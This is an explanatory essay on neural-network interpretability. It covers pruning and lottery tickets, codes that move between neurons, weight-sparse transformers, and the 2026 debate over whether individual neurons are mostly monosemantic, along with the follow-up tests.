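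The third process is the *race* among neurons with the same target. Those that grow first correct most of the errors, which weakens the error signal for all of them. The slower ones stop growing before they catch up, so their weights are small and pruning can later remove them. On this account, a winning ticket consists of neurons that happened to start near a useful direction.

Neurons that end up pointing in exactly the same direction are also interchangeable, and merging them doesn't change the output. Pinson tested this on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with aeroplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. Starting from very small weights, a network with 250 hidden neurons learned 200 of these images. Merging the neurons that were almost perfectly aligned reduced the number of neurons to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

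Neurons could no longer be merged without raising the loss when the starting weights were a more usual size, or with 2,000 images. The angle early in training still predicted which neurons would end up largest, but the difference between those neurons and the rest was less clear. Competition between neurons may therefore help explain pruning in ordinary networks, while exact duplicates may be specific to networks with small starting weights.

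When several neurons duplicate one another, a single neuron is the wrong unit of explanation, because the random initialization determines which duplicate has the largest weights. Grouping aligned neurons before ablating them makes more sense. Pruning by weight size too early can also miss expert neurons, because some groups learn later than others. If trucks were harder to learn than the other classes, an early mask could leave out the truck neurons before they had started to learn.

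Alignment also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning to a person, although Pinson links the two. One class here contained both aeroplanes and cats, so a neuron aligned with that class may respond to either or both.

### Features that change neurons

Another problem with naming experts from a retrained ticket is that the same feature can end up on a different neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit studied this in a toy model whose features they knew in advance. The network evaluates a logical formula made of *clauses*, such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". A clause is true if all four of its inputs are on, and the formula is true if any clause is.

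Training gives the hidden neurons recognisable *codes* for the clauses. A neuron that counts in favour of "true" carries the code for a clause if its weights to all four inputs are positive. A neuron that counts against "true" uses one positive weight and three negative ones. The inputs pass through a mixing step before they reach the hidden neurons, so these patterns are invisible in the raw weights W₁. Multiplying by the mixing matrix C₀ makes them visible:

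C₁ = W₁C₀

Each row of C₁ represents a neuron, and each group of four columns represents a clause. A neuron can carry codes for several clauses at once, which makes this a small model of superposition.

In one run, the full network reached 97.8% accuracy. When Bebchuk and Shavit kept only the largest 25% of its first-layer weights, accuracy fell to 72.5% without retraining. Applying the same mask to the initial weights gave 85.6%, and retraining from there gave 96.3%. So the ticket was trainable, although it was a poor copy of the trained network. Masking the initial weights had brought many patterns in C₁ closer to proper codes before retraining.

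At the start of retraining, one neuron was close to carrying four codes. It kept three, and the fourth developed on another neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit found that training tends to reject promising patterns on neurons that already carry several codes, because the codes interfere with one another. They conclude that a ticket preserves a *family* of codes, meaning a clause and its pattern of signs, regardless of which neuron carries them.

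In networks with 32 hidden neurons and half their first-layer weights kept, retrained tickets recovered 53% of the full network's codes on the same neuron, compared with 20% for random masks. Recovery was consistently higher when a code could count as recovered on any suitable neuron. The 53% is close to the share of interpretable neurons that kept their concept in Frankle and Bau's pruned ResNet-50, though the two figures measure different things.

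If image classifiers behave similarly, a ticket may keep the features the full network uses for trucks but often move them to other neurons. Matching whole neurons, as Adnan and colleagues did, couldn't fully correct for this, because one code can move while the others on the same neuron stay. Ablating a neuron that carries three codes would also damage three clauses. To be useful, a description of an expert here should give the clause, its code, and the neurons that carry that code in the network being studied.

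Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas. Photographs have no predefined list of clauses, so it is much harder to tell whether a feature has moved or the network has replaced it with another.

### Training transformers with few connections

One can train a network with too few connections to become tangled, rather than untangle a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

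They then looked for the circuit behind each of several simple, hand-written tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. They fitted a mask to the trained model to search for the smallest set of parts that still did the task well. They held every removed part at its average activation instead of zero, which left constant signals in place.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuits from the full models, performance on the tasks collapsed. There is therefore evidence that the circuits are sufficient for the tasks and that the full models use them. Most class masks for image classifiers lack this combination of evidence.

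The circuit for quotation marks contains two easily described neurons. One is active at any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. However, neither is specific to one answer, because the model uses both whether the right answer is a single or a double mark.

At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights predict text less well, and Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Like the image classifiers trained with class-specific branches, these models show what training can produce rather than how ordinary networks work.

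*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once, rather than how many connections they have. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% correctly, a relative improvement of 43% over its score for a dense model with the same loss. This implies a score of about 61% for the dense model, where guessing would get 50%. The sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe, but sorting texts doesn't test whether the model needs them.

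### The dispute over clean neurons

These methods assume that ordinary neurons are too tangled to interpret directly. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argues that they mostly are not. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and helped make the original case for superposition.

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side is a *pole*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

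Counting poles gives a higher share of clean units than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one meaning on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two clean poles. If the two sides were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have a single main job on each side. This matters for ablation because switching off a neuron removes both sides.

Cammarata's first piece of evidence is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. He now thinks it detects a V shape, found in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

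The retraining experiments are stronger evidence than one reinterpreted neuron. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with a more modern architecture on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated features.

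He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's meaning extends to related patterns during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The steps are related, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

### How loose is "one main job"?

The same example shows why critics object. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. A chain of small steps can connect almost anything, and people can easily find a common theme after seeing the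 examples.

Cammarata offers 90% as a rough figure and acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one thing and on which weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He considers the reason that things share a neuron more important than the figure.

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also points out that the rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% comes from Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which studied GPT-2 XL, an older model. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his new figure as about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase, but a looser criterion for interpretability could explain part of it.

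Others doubt that the result changes much even if the estimate holds. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda also worries that neurons with understandable meanings could do something unexpected in combination. In the four-neuron example, only the combination was specific to trucks.

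### Tests that followed the essay

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It uses a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and partly answers the objection about loose definitions by testing whether descriptions predict what neurons do.

Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the ablated neuron with these simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The researchers also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than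 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach is stricter than looking for a common theme because it depends on what the neuron does in the network. They still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

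They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed text raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies on few neurons at a time. Different neurons may be weak on different texts, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of neurons are dispensable.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the cases the study sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

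There is also evidence that neurons can serve as parts of useful circuits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues on how a model matches verbs to their subjects. For this task, circuits built from ordinary neurons were about as sparse and faithful as circuits built from the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to re-express activations as many rarely active features.

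### One meaning and one class

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a network might have no class experts. A classifier could use a neuron that detects only V shapes to recognise cats, foxes and cars, and ablating that neuron could impair recognition of all three. The John neuron likewise contributes to more than one fact.

A class can also depend on many easily described neurons without needing any one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An image classifier could similarly recognise trucks using a combination of neurons for wheels, cargo beds and windscreens.

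Conversely, a polysemantic neuron can meet the definition of a truck expert. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 3.0 on trucks and 2.0 on leopards, and other neurons supply plenty of evidence for leopards. Suppose also that ablating the first neuron lowers accuracy on trucks from 92% to 40% but doesn't change accuracy on leopards. It then counts as a truck expert even though it also responds to leopards.

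Cammarata's retrained classifiers would be well suited to studying how what a neuron responds to relates to which classes depend on it. If neurons respond to a narrower range of inputs in larger networks, ablating a single neuron should damage fewer classes as the network grows. But larger networks may also have more neurons that can replace one another, so the damage could become too small to measure before it is limited to one class.
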